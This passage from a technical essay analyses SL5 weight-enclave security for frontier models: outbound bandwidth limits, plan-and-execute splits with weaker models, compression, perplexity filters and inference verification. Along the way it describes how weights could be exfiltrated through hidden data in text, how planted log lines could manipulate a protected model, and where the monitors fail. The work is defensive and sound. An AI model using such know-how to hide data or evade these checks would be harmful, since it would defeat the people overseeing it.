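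Agents are the most important case for an AI company, and they fit the nine-in-ten assumption worst. Yuan and colleagues ran two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used five sets of tasks, including software engineering, data analysis and general web research, and sorted everything the models wrote into reasoning, messages and tool calls. Reasoning made up 45.8% to 67.6% of Gemma's output and 29.0% to 40.7% of Qwen's. On four of the five sets, Qwen spent more than half of its output on tool calls.

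A tool call is an instruction to do something, such as run a command or replace part of a file, so a filter can't discard it without stopping the work. Calls that carry code to the research network have to cross the boundary. With only the reasoning removed, the running example looks like this:

| Output that stays inside | Share of tokens | Link needed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48 Mbit/s | 1.9 days |
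| Reasoning, Qwen agent, lowest of five task sets | 29% | 34 Mbit/s | 2.7 days |
| Reasoning, Gemma agent, highest of five task sets | 68% | 16 Mbit/s | 6.0 days |
| Nine tokens in ten | 90% | 4.8 Mbit/s | 19 days |

Both models are small compared with those of leading companies, which may reason for longer between calls. But this method alone would bring output under 1 Mbit/s only if 47 of every 48 tokens were reasoning, and the share is much lower for all of these agents.

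A company can reduce output further by shortening the agent's tool calls. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model Qwen3 32B, that responds to alarms in a working system. When the agent wrote new code for each alarm, it produced 14,998 tokens on average, of which 9,505 were not reasoning. When it could call ready-made tools by name instead, the average fell to 6,225 tokens, of which 3,094 were not reasoning. The tools therefore removed about two-thirds of the tokens that might have to leave the enclave. The researchers were trying to make the agent faster, not to limit the data leaving an enclave, but the same change would save bandwidth wherever an agent repeats similar jobs. It would help less with research code, which is often new each time.

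Some tool calls don't need to leave the enclave. According to Yuan and colleagues, agents spend much of their early effort reading and searching files, and only later edit and run them. Since incoming data is unlimited, a company could copy the files into the enclave and let the agent read them there with a few approved search tools. This would probably reduce outgoing data by a smaller fraction than it reduces outgoing calls, because a request to read a file is much shorter than a request to rewrite one.

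Reasoning can also reduce the number of tool calls. On the data analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 rounds of tool use with reasoning on and 109 with it off. Without reasoning, it got stuck in a loop and tried to edit files 2,757 times, failing 95.4% of the time. If those files had been outside an enclave, every failed attempt would have used up part of the outbound limit. The difference was smaller for Qwen, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Still, a company short of bandwidth has some reason to let its agents reason for longer before they act.

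### Low-bandwidth gateways

Some engineers have considered connections much slower than 1 Mbit/s. In January 2026, Hacker News user luiscosio, who said he worked on SL5, wrote that "we're prototyping ideas like air-gapped or very low-bandwidth inference gateways". Such a gateway would pass questions and answers over a monitored serial cable, light beam or sound link. The aim was to think through how people might use models far more capable and dangerous than today's, and he didn't claim that the approach was practical for current ones.

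The SL5 Task Force lists a Luis Cosio among its technical staff and promises "functional prototypes of new security measures", but its description of the project doesn't mention gateways. SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with people who want to work on AI safety, includes a related plan in its spring 2026 list, *Research Projects*. Gabriel Kulp, a RAND researcher acting in a personal capacity, proposes to build a demonstration system for air-gapped work with frontier models at SL5. Neither the forum comment nor the project description gives a data rate or a test result, so for now they show interest in the idea but not how well it works.

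Such a gateway would severely limit output, as a rough calculation shows. Serial cables commonly run at 115,200 bits a second, and at that speed the 1 TB of weights would take about 2.2 years to leave. The same cable could carry at most 3,600 tokens a second, or one token every eight seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. A few people could comfortably question a model over this link, but a company could not run its research through it unless nearly all the work stayed inside.

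*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes another kind of gateway, in which the narrow channel carries answers to questions instead of finished text. A less capable model outside the enclave responds to the user. When it needs help, it sends questions to the strongest model, which can reply with only a limited number of bits, and the weaker model then writes the full response. Ten yes-or-no replies take up 10 bits, while a 500-token answer takes up 16,000. However, the strong model can help only with what the weaker model's questions cover.

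## Sending out plans for weaker models to carry out

The strong model can also plan work for weaker models, instead of only answering their questions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that, for research, the protected model would plan an experiment inside the weight enclave and less capable models in the research network would carry it out. Sending out a plan lets another model write the code outside the enclave, so the strong model doesn't have to send out every line, as it would if only its reasoning trace were removed.

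A researcher can describe many experiments in two or three pages, but an agent that carries one out may write thousands of pages of reasoning, code, commands and repairs, and the programs it runs add logs. If the enclave sends out a plan for a weaker model to carry out, all of that text is written in the research network and stays there. The weaker models also need less protection. SC-7(21) already places lower-risk models outside the enclave, and a company could even use a model with public weights, which don't need protection from theft.

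The executor has to be good enough to do research work, and the better it is, the more its weights are worth to a thief. The scheme suits a period when the best model is far more valuable than the second best, but the second best can follow instructions well. Thiergart and colleagues do not say how capable the executor should be.

### One experiment, counted in tokens

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new way of adjusting the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) lets a small model reach the same accuracy with less computation. The experiment doesn't need the protected weights, so it can run outside the enclave. The token counts in this example are assumptions.

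1. The researcher sends a request of 300 tokens into the enclave. Nothing crosses outward.
2. The protected model reasons for as long as it needs, then sends out a plan of 2,000 tokens. The plan names the model sizes, the data, the method to compare against, the number of repeats and the measurement that would settle the question.
3. A weaker model in the research network writes 2 million tokens while it implements the plan. Nothing crosses outward.
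4. The weaker model sends in a table of results and the logs of two failed runs, 20,000 tokens in all. Again, nothing crosses outward.
5. The protected model sees that the failed runs used too high a learning rate and sends out a revised plan of 2,000 tokens.

At 4 bytes a token, the first plan takes up 8 kB and crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in 64 milliseconds. The implementation would take up 8 MB and need 64 seconds. If the first plan worked, the scheme would therefore cut the outgoing text by a factor of 1,000. Experiments seldom work the first time, though, and the saving shrinks with every correction:

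| What the protected model sends after the first plan | Total outgoing tokens | Saving against 2 million tokens | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 1,000 times | 0.06 seconds |
| Ten notes of 500 tokens | 7,000 | 286 times | 0.2 seconds |
| Ten full plans of 2,000 tokens | 22,000 | 91 times | 0.7 seconds |
| Ten full plans, each with 8,000 tokens of code | 102,000 | 20 times | 3.3 seconds |

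The 30,000 agents in the running example write about 130 billion tokens a day, enough for about 65,000 implementations of this length. If the company runs that many experiments a day, the 1 Mbit/s limit allows about 41,700 outgoing tokens for each. Ten full revisions fit within that allowance, but ten revisions with code need more than twice as much.

The factor of 1,000 also overstates the saving, because it compares the plan with everything the weaker model writes. The alternative is for the protected model to do the work itself. A stronger model might finish in 500,000 tokens, and if half of those were reasoning, only 250,000 would have to leave. Sending a plan and ten full revisions would reduce that by a factor of 11. The apparent saving also doubles if the weaker model needs 4 million tokens instead of 2 million, although the same number of bytes crosses the boundary. The number of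 outgoing tokens per finished experiment is a better measure.

### Experiments with planners and executors

Several research groups have paired a strong model with a weaker one, mostly to save money. Commercial providers charge for both what a model reads and what it writes, but the enclave's outbound limit applies only to what the strong model writes. A method that saves a customer money can therefore still use much of the outbound limit.

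In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with small open models that can run on a personal computer, and asked them questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. Only the small model read the documents. GPT-4o wrote a short program that divided each document into chunks and each question into simple jobs. The small model did the jobs and returned its findings, and GPT-4o then either answered or began another round. With a small model of 8 billion parameters, the pair answered 70.9% of the questions correctly on average, against 72.4% for GPT-4o alone and 44.4% for the small model alone.

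The cost fell by a factor of 5.7 because GPT-4o read much less. On the financial reports, it read about 16,000 tokens per question instead of 103,000. But it wrote 1,290 tokens instead of 320, and on the medical records it wrote about nine times as much as it did alone. If GPT-4o ran inside an enclave with an outbound limit, this arrangement would increase the data leaving the enclave. The answers were so short that GPT-4o's instructions to the small model were longer than the answers they replaced.

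Generating jobs with a program, as this design does, would still be useful in an enclave. A program of fewer than 15 lines could generate hundreds of jobs, so the number of instructions the small model received did not depend on how much GPT-4o wrote. A plan for an experiment could likewise use a loop to run one test for every combination of model size and learning rate.

Coding is closer to the work an AI company would want done. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested many combinations of planner and executor on five sets of tasks, including SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to repair real software faults. With GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7, a much cheaper model, as executor, the pair repaired 76.2% of the faults. GPT-5.4 repaired 68.2% when it filled both roles, and MiniMax-M2.7 only 20.2%. This is the most encouraging result for the SL5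 proposal, because the executor did poorly on its own but outperformed GPT-5.4 when it followed GPT-5.4's plans.

Other pairs did much worse. The smaller open model Qwen3.5-27B repaired 39.8% with GPT-5.4's plans, compared with 47.6% with its own. GLM-5.1 repaired only 32.0% with plans from Claude Opus 4.6, although each model scored above 66% alone. Yet GLM-5.1 repaired 72.0% with plans from the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, so a planner's strength was a poor predictor of how useful its plans were.

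Whether a larger model helped more as the planner or the executor depended on the task. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a small Qwen model with a larger one on questions about medical records, the score rose by 29 percentage points with the larger model as planner and by 3 with it as executor. On financial documents, a larger executor raised the score by 34 points, while a larger planner slightly lowered it. They explain that the medical tasks depend on choosing one correct request, while the financial tasks involve long searches through documents. A research experiment needs both good choices and long execution, so a strong plan probably won't be enough if the executor is weak.

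They also report that in one financial run, a planner wrote 634 tokens per task while the executor read 239,071. The planner's figure supports the claim that plans are short. The ratio between the two figures doesn't measure the saving, because the executor reread the same growing transcript at every turn, and its figure doesn't show how much it wrote.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested how much the plan matters by keeping the executor fixed, the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B, and changing only the source of its plan. On 500 software faults, Qwen repaired 42.8% without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. About a third of the gain therefore came from having any plan, and the rest from having a stronger planner. Plans from Opus 4.5, the more capable Claude model, raised the repair rate to only 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on the settings.

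The planners could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before they wrote anything down. With an enclave, each turn might send a request across the boundary. At 100 tokens a request, 500 turns would use 50,000 tokens, more than the 41,700 budgeted for a whole experiment. The company could avoid this by keeping a copy of the code inside the enclave.

In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), the strong model, GPT-6.1-Sol, instead stayed in charge of each coding task and wrote the final code, while small models searched the files and ran tests. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 long tasks alone. With Qwen3.8-27B as the helper, it also solved 29, at a third of the cost, and with a 2-billion-parameter helper it solved 30. Neither helper could have replaced it. Working alone on 30 of the tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved five and the smaller model solved none.

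| Study and task | Strong model with weaker model | Strong model alone | Together | Weaker model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan and colleagues, document questions | GPT-4o, Llama 8B | 72.4% | 70.9% | 44.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, software faults | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 68.2% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, software faults | GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-27B | 68.2% | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| Gu and Lin, long coding tasks | GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B | 58% | 58% | 17% (on 30 of the 50 tasks) |

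The most consistent success in coding thus came from dividing the work so that the strong model still wrote the difficult code, which is not what the SL5 draft proposes. Gu and Lin's arrangement would still send less across the boundary than a strong model working alone, since calls to GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 176 to 47 per task. But GPT-6.1-Sol edited code about as often as before, and every edit would have to leave the enclave. All these tasks also had answers that a test or an answer key could check. An open research question has neither, so a weaker model's mistakes would be harder to notice.

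### How plans fail

A plan can leave out something that its author takes for granted. The protected model and the executor may interpret "Use the standard settings" differently, in which case the executor runs a different experiment from the one intended. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 scored lower for a similar reason. Its plans may have assumed reasoning that a 30-billion-parameter model couldn't do reliably.

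The obvious remedy is a more detailed plan, which would add little data, since even 10,000 tokens take up only 40 kB. But executors may not follow a long plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measured how often agents kept to the structure of their own plans when working on software faults. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 25.4% of cases and Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5%. For Qwen, the figure fell from 47.9% with the shortest plans to 3.6% with the longest. The same model wrote and executed each plan, so misunderstandings between two models cannot be the cause. Some of the departures may have been sensible, but a protected model in an enclave would need a report of any departures, or it might interpret the results as if the executor had followed the plan.

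Sending one step at a time works better for small models. Narayan and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model requests with one to four parts, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 15% as the number of parts rose. Eight short messages use about as many outgoing tokens as one long message, so splitting a plan uses little extra bandwidth, but it is slower because the executor has to wait for each new step.

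A flawed plan is more dangerous than a vague one if the model carrying it out can't recognise the flaw. GLM-5.1 repaired 68.0% of the faults when following its own plans, but less than half as many when following Opus 4.6's. The scores alone don't show whether Opus 4.6's plans were wrong or just unsuited to GLM-5.1, but in either case GLM-5.1 usually failed to recover.

A second model inside the enclave could check each plan before it leaves, which would use no outgoing bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues tested this on tasks that involve a wide range of software tools, with MiniMax-M2.7 carrying out the plans. When GPT-5.4 checked plans by GLM-5.1, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.8%. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from checking its own plans, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked them. They conclude that a checker helps only if it could write a better plan than the planner.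 The planner in an enclave would usually be the company's best model, so most of its mistakes would be found only when the results arrived.

Some errors won't show up in the results. If the weaker model accidentally includes the test questions in the training data, the new method will appear to work very well, and the weaker model will report a success. The protected model might find the error, but only by reading the code.

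Here the enclave has an advantage over a paying customer. Gu and Lin return only the helper's final report to the strong model, which saves money but means the model doesn't see the details. An enclave can take in all the code and every log without using any of its outbound limit. Reading them takes more computing, and 2 million tokens would be twice what GPT-6.1-Sol could hold in its context in that study, so the protected model would have to read them in parts. It might then send out a correction of only one line.

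If the executor still can't fix the problem, the protected model can write the difficult code itself. A 500-line program is about 5,000 tokens, so a budget of 41,700 tokens covers the first plan, seven such programs and several short corrections. This mixed approach looks more promising than sending only high-level plans, because it uses the strong model for the work that weaker models do badly, as Gu and Lin did, and leaves the routine code, test runs and logs outside the enclave.

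### Screening the results

The outbound limit doesn't restrict results, which travel into the enclave, but they can carry an attack. They come from code that has not passed full human review, and one of its data sets or software libraries might contain text meant to manipulate the protected model. For example, an attacker could plant a line in a log saying that the researchers have changed their minds and want the next plan to include details of an unpublished training method. A plan of 2,000 tokens could easily hold a short secret, and the plan may be worth stealing even without one. An attacker could also falsify the results and send months of research in the wrong direction.

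Thiergart and colleagues require external data to be screened. Under control AC-4, this data is held in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated checks. AC-4(15) requires organisations to look for attempts to poison a model's training or to jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its rules), and AC-4(9) requires people to review anything the automated checks flag. Results from the research network are not external data in this sense, so the staging rule doesn't clearly apply to them. But AC-4(15) covers all data that an AI model could take as input, and a cautious company would screen returned results too.

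The screening may not work against a capable opponent. Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and say the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Screening is easier if the company restricts what the executor may return. A form that accepts only numbers in fixed fields cannot carry a hidden instruction, although the numbers may be false. In Gu and Lin's search tasks, a program checks whether each quotation in a helper's report appears in the source. A similar program could compare the reported results with the original measurements.

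A protected model that receives only a form filled in with numbers can't diagnose errors that the executor missed. It needs code and raw logs for that, and these are the hardest material to screen. The company therefore has to weigh the risk of missing mistakes against the risk of letting attacks in. It could accept only numbers by default and request the raw material when something looks wrong, but it would then miss errors that make a result look successful, such as test questions in the training data.

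Human review would be a heavy burden at this scale. If each experiment returns ten rounds of results at 20,000 tokens each, that is about 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If automated checks flagged 1% of the text from 65,000 experiments a day, reviewing it would take about 6,500 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 800 people. Thiergart and colleagues allow a company to review only a sample of the flagged text, and a company running this many experiments would have little choice but to do so. The capacity of staff and software to screen the results could limit the pace of research before the outbound link does.

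## Compressing and verifying full outputs instead

A weaker model working from a plan will sometimes do worse work than the protected model would have done, and the company accepts this to save bandwidth. Greenblatt's main proposal avoids that loss by having the protected model write the whole answer. A program inside the enclave compresses the answer into far fewer bits, and a program outside restores it word for word. Other researchers have since proposed a way to check outgoing answers for hidden data. If both ideas work, readers outside the enclave will get answers as good, or nearly as good, as the protected model's.

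### The same weak model on both sides

Text takes up less space when a program can predict it. Ordinary compression programs such as gzip mostly look for repeated strings, but a language model predicts text much better than that. Greenblatt would therefore put a copy of the same weak model on each side of the boundary. It should be a model that the company can afford to lose, such as an open model or an older one of its own. In his post for Redwood Research, an answer travels like this:

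1. The outer data centre receives a question, gives it an identifier and sends both inward. It also sends a seed, a number that fixes the random choices involved in picking each word.
2. The protected model, in the inner data centre, writes its answer.
3. The weak model beside it calculates a probability for each token of that answer. A coding program uses these probabilities to turn the answer into a string of bits.
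4. The bits and the identifier cross the boundary. The question and the seed don't have to, because the outer data centre already has them.
5. The weak model in the outer data centre calculates the same probabilities, and the program uses them to recover the exact answer.

The coding method, arithmetic coding, dates from the 1970s and represents a whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) illustrates it with a language of two letters, A with a probability of 0.8 and B with a probability of 0.2. The coder assigns the first 80% of the interval from 0 to 1 to A and the rest to B. After each letter, it keeps only that letter's part and divides it again in the same proportions. The three-letter message AAA ends with the interval from 0 to 0.512, and one bit is enough to specify a number in it. AAB ends with the interval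 from 0.512 to 0.64, which takes three bits, and BBB ends with the interval from 0.992 to 1, which takes seven.

With a language model, tokens replace the letters, and the proportions change at every step. If the weak model gave a token probability q, the token costs about **−log₂(q)** bits:

| Probability from the weak model (q) | Cost of the token |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
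| 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

Each of these tokens would take 32 bits as plain text. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the weak model gives eight of them a probability of 0.9, one 0.5 and one 0.01. The answer then compresses from 320 bits to 8.9, and the least likely token accounts for three-quarters of the 8.9 bits. Most of the bandwidth therefore goes to tokens that the weak model would not have written, and these are the tokens for which the company wanted the better model.

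### The distance between the two models

The average number of bits needed to send a token has two parts. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain the protected model's choice is. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical distance between the two models' predictions, which equals the extra bits needed when coding with the weak model's probabilities instead of the protected model's. For example, suppose the protected model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the weak model gives each 0.5. Sending either word then takes one bit. On average, 0.47 of that bit is entropy and 0.53 is KL divergence.

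The shared seed could remove the entropy from the amount of data sent. If both models gave the two words identical probabilities, the outer data centre could use the seed to make the same random choice, and nothing would have to cross the boundary. Greenblatt therefore expects the amount to fall to roughly the KL divergence alone, but is not certain which coding scheme would achieve this.

It would then be useful to make the two models more alike. Greenblatt would train the weak model to imitate the protected one, and train the protected model to write short answers that depart from the weak model's predictions only where this improves the answer. Many companies already have a reason to do something similar, because they speed up large models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it. Greenblatt expects the training objective to be almost the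 same. However, making the protected model too similar to the weak one would sacrifice some of the quality that the company was trying to preserve.

In 2024, he hoped that all this might bring outputs down to 0.1 bits per token, but he called this optimistic and said he was "radically uncertain".

### Delay, overhead and rounding errors

People using a chatbot expect to see the answer as the model writes it, so the inner data centre has to send many small messages. A standard internet header is at least 320 bits, while ten tokens at 2 bits each take up only 20. Greenblatt would combine pieces of many answers, such as ten tokens from each of 128. At 50 tokens a second, each user would wait a fifth of a second for the next piece. At 2 bits per token, the contents come to 2,560 bits and a standard header adds 12.5%. At 0.1 bits per token, the header would be more than twice as large as the contents,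 so he suggests writing a new protocol with batch identifiers of 8 or 16 bits. Header overhead is less of a problem for agents in a research network, since most can wait for a complete instruction.

Decoding also takes computing power. The weak model outside has to process an answer one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. If a tenth of the tokens in the running example leave the enclave, the research network has to decode 150,000 tokens a second.

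A more serious difficulty is that both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that they may not, because accelerators can add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware and the workload, which changes the last digits of the result. That difference can lead the decoder to the wrong token, and every later prediction is then based on the wrong text. Matching hardware, software and batch sizes on both sides should prevent this. The paper also proposes restarting the code at regular intervals, so that an error spoils only one block, but it treats reliable decoding across different machines as unsolved.

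Failures use bandwidth too. A 500-token answer takes 1,000 bits at 2 bits per token, and another 16,000 if the company has to send it again as plain text. If one answer in 100 fails, the average amount of data sent per answer rises by 16%.

### How small the text gets

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Roy Rinberg, Annabelle Carrell, Simon Henniger, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, also contains the most detailed measurements made with weight security in mind. Carlini and Warr work at Anthropic. The paper covers tests of lossless compression, which restores every token, and lossy methods, which replace the answer with something shorter.

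The lossless compression experiments used the small open model Mistral-7B and a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of ten topics. Mistral alone compressed the text to about 2.7 bits per token. When a program chose an adapter using only the user's question, this fell to 1.4, or 1.5 on a second collection of conversations. The program picked the matching adapter only about half the time, but even a wrong adapter improved compression. Code and technical text, which matter most to an AI company, went from about 4.2 bits per token to 1.5.

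The paper reports a compressed size of about 10% of the original, but it measures the original at 15 bits per token. Compared with plain text at 32 bits per token, the compressed output is 22 times smaller. One passage gives a lossless result about three times better than this, which conflicts with the paper's tables. Chatbot conversations are relatively easy to compress. On Wikipedia articles, the same approach needed about 2.2 bits per token.

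The simpler lossy method was to have the model rewrite its own answer. Claude Opus solved 90 competition mathematics problems, then restated each solution as briefly as it could, and Mistral compressed the result. This roughly halved the compressed size, to about 0.6 bits per token of the original answer. It didn't save more because the rewriting removed phrases like "Step 1" and "Therefore", which already took almost no data to send. The researchers also tried generating ten ordinary answers and sending the most compressible, which saved only about 14% and hardly affected accuracy. They did not ask people whether the short rewrites were as useful as the originals.

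The other lossy method is the gateway that sends out only yes-or-no replies. The researchers tested it with Claude Haiku as the weaker model, on problems that Haiku failed and Opus solved. With ten replies from Opus, Haiku corrected its answers to between 7% and 72% of these problems, depending on the test. The highest figure comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Opus had the correct answers throughout.

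A company would not have the correct answers, so a more informative test is the one in which Opus relied on its own solutions and a judge could end the exchange early. Across eight sets of problems that at least one Claude model had failed, Haiku corrected 22.0% on average when Opus answered its questions and 21.9% when Haiku answered them itself. The bits from Opus therefore added almost nothing in that test, and nearly all the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work.

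| Method | What the reader receives | Bits per token of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The exact answer | 32 |
| Mistral-7B alone | The exact answer | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B with topic adapters | The exact answer | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Short rewrite, then compression | A shorter answer | About 0.6 |
| Ten yes-or-no replies | A weaker model's answer | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Greenblatt's hope in 2024 | The exact answer | 0.1 |

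Exact text therefore takes about 14 times as much data as Greenblatt hoped, and the only method that gets below his figure doesn't deliver the protected model's answer. But none of these experiments tested his full scheme. The adapters learned topics rather than the habits of one particular model, the coding didn't use a shared seed, and nobody trained the stronger model to be easier to predict.

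In an experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The larger model always chose its most probable token, so there was no randomness to transmit. The answers compressed to less than 1 bit per token, and compression improved as both models grew. Greenblatt still thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures. A company planning a link today should assume 1.5 to 2 bits per token and treat anything much lower as a research goal.

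### The running example, compressed

If nine tokens in ten stay inside the enclave, the agents need 4.8 Mbit/s to send the rest as plain text. Compressing the text from 32 bits per token to 2 reduces this to 0.3 Mbit/s, which is under the limit of 1 Mbit/s. The company could then lower the limit to 0.3 Mbit/s, so that a thief who used the whole link would need 309 days instead of 93 to copy the uncompressed weights. Or it could keep the 1 Mbit/s limit and run about three times as many agents.

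| Output that leaves the enclave | Link for plain text | Link at 2 bits per token | Time to copy 1 TB over the compressed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 48 Mbit/s | 3.0 Mbit/s | 31 days |
| All but the reasoning, Qwen agent, lowest of five task sets | 34 Mbit/s | 2.1 Mbit/s | 43 days |
| All but the reasoning, Gemma agent, highest of five task sets | 16 Mbit/s | 0.97 Mbit/s | 95 days |
| One token in ten | 4.8 Mbit/s | 0.3 Mbit/s | 309 days |

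Compression alone leaves the company at three times its limit, so it still has to keep some text inside. That may make compression less effective, because the weak model outside has less text to base its predictions on. For example, the last line of a calculation might make the final number easy to predict, so the number would take more bits to send if the calculation stayed inside. None of these experiments measured agents' tool calls. The company does have some room for error, because with one token in ten leaving, it stays within 1 Mbit/s as long as each token averages less than 6.7 bits.

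The company doesn't have to trust the compression program, because an intruder who took it over would still have to send the weights over a 0.3 Mbit/s link.

### Blocking improbable text

Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a small language model to measure the perplexity of everything that leaves the data centre, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. Model weights written out as text look like gibberish, so the filter would block or flag them. The company could allow for many false alarms by letting 100 MB of flagged text through each day, and a thief confined to that allowance would still need 20,000 days, about 55 years, to steal a 2 TB model. The filter could also check text after it had left, so users wouldn't have to wait.

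Greenblatt argued in the discussion of Karvonen's post that compressing the text works better than filtering it. A thief can hide data in natural text too, so text that passes the filter isn't necessarily harmless. And if text is predictable enough to pass, the company can compress it and set a hard limit on the number of bits. Gibberish doesn't help a thief on a compressed link. Under the coding formula, a token with a probability of one in 32,000 takes 15 bits to send, so the text uses up the link as fast as it carries data. Compression can also use the shared seed, whereas a filter that sees only finished text has to allow for all the random variation in the protected model's wording.

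Others in the discussion replied that the company can both filter and compress the text by filtering it first. They said that text has to look less natural as it carries more hidden data, so a filter would at least slow the thief down. They expected the filter to work best against someone who controls only some of the machines.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger when the intruder controls everything up to the cable, because the compressed link already restricts that intruder to the same number of bits. A filter is still a sensible addition for catching less careful attackers, since it takes few resources to run and can alert people to a theft, which a limit on the link can't do.

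### Checking that the model wrote the text

The company can make a much more precise alarm by recalculating what the protected model should have written. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call this inference verification in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In the formula for how long a theft takes, compression reduces B, the outbound limit the company needs, while verification reduces f, the share of the link a thief can use unnoticed.

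The check works because a model can produce very few different tokens at each step once the company has fixed the question, the settings and the seed. Suppose the next token could be "car" with a probability of 60%, "bus" with 30% or "tram" with 10%. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so that "car" covers the numbers up to 0.60 and "bus" those from 0.60 to 0.90. If the seed produces 0.61, the model writes "bus". Another machine might round differently, give "car" 61.5% and write "car" from the same seed. But rounding would not make a machine that runs the model correctly write "tram". Rinberg and colleagues used a different method of drawing tokens in their tests, but the same principle applies.

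A gateway records every question, answer and seed, and the model version. A separate verification server then takes a random sample of these records and recalculates the token probabilities. For each token, it estimates how likely a machine running the model correctly would have been to produce it, given ordinary rounding errors. Security staff investigate if too many tokens look improbable. The company can also hold each answer back until it passes, and have the model write a new one if it fails. The same check would reveal faults in the company's software, which is another reason to build it.

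To measure how much could leak, Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. A position where it accepts only one token can't carry hidden data, and a position where it accepts two can carry at most one bit. They used four open models to generate answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user questions, and rounding left the next token in doubt at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B, the largest model, less than 0.5% of the text's capacity remained available for hidden data, so a theft that avoided detection would take at least 200 times as long. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, and they expect real leaks to be smaller. Under stricter rules for protecting the seeds, their simplified formula gives about 0.02 bits per token, though they are unsure how closely real systems would fit it.

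The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens and the company checks all 13 billion that leave the enclave each day in the running example, it would get up to 130 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 1.3 million at the second. Either is too many for staff to investigate individually. The company would have to combine the scores by user, by machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify which, because the choice depends on the attack the company expects.

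Checking text takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier already has the finished text and can process every position at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times as efficient as writing for short texts, and more so for long ones. Checking everything would therefore add roughly a fifth to a third to the computing needed to run the model. Keeping the reasoning trace inside the enclave doesn't reduce this addition, because the answer depends on the trace and the verifier has to process both.

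Checking a random sample takes far less work. If 1% of messages contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. Anthropic's agents made over 32 million decisions a day in August. If each decision produced one message, the larger sample would be about 0.04% of a day's messages. Since a single odd message is weak evidence, the company would probably want the larger sample.

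The guarantee assumes that the records are complete and cannot be altered, that the intruder cannot influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and that there are no side channels. Above all, the verification server must remain secure even if the machines that run the model are compromised, so its location and protection matter as much as its calculations. Because the server needs its own copy of the weights, it must also be inside a weight enclave, which adds another system to defend.

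The evidence also has gaps. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the running example. The questions came from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is still unknown how much more could leak with other kinds of question. They tested standard text generation, so a company that uses speculative decoding would have to adapt the check. The check only confirms that the model wrote the text, so it doesn't protect against a model designed to reveal its own weights.

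The benefits of compression and verification do not multiply. If the 0.5% applies to plain text at 32 bits per token, a thief can hide at most 0.16 bits in each token. Compression doesn't change that amount, which depends on how many tokens the verifier accepts, not on how the company encodes them. With one token in ten leaving the enclave, an undetected theft of 1 TB would take more than ten years with or without compression. But if the verifier failed or the intruder didn't mind being detected, only the limit on the link would slow the theft. The weights could then leave in 19 days over the 4.8 Mbit/s link that plain text needs, or in 309 days over the slower link that compressed text needs.

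## How much output is needed compared with the size of the weights

The running example assumes a 1 TB model and a company that sends out only its own agents' work. With a smaller model or more output, a limit on outgoing data protects the weights much less. The protection depends on R, the total output a company has to send out while the model is worth stealing, divided by the size of the weights. If that period lasts L days and the link is just fast enough for the output, a thief who uses the whole link and doesn't compress the weights needs L / R days. For a period of 180 days, the theft takes all 180 days if R is 1 and less than two days if R is 100.

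### Greenblatt's argument from the cost of training

Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty about his proposal. In 2024 he estimated it without any company's private figures, by reasoning about how a developer would divide its spending:

1. If a company's best model processed far more text in use than it saw in training, the company would gain by spending more on training a better one. The text it processes in use should therefore be at most 10 to 100 times its training text, and perhaps much less.
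2. According to the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the best model for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter.
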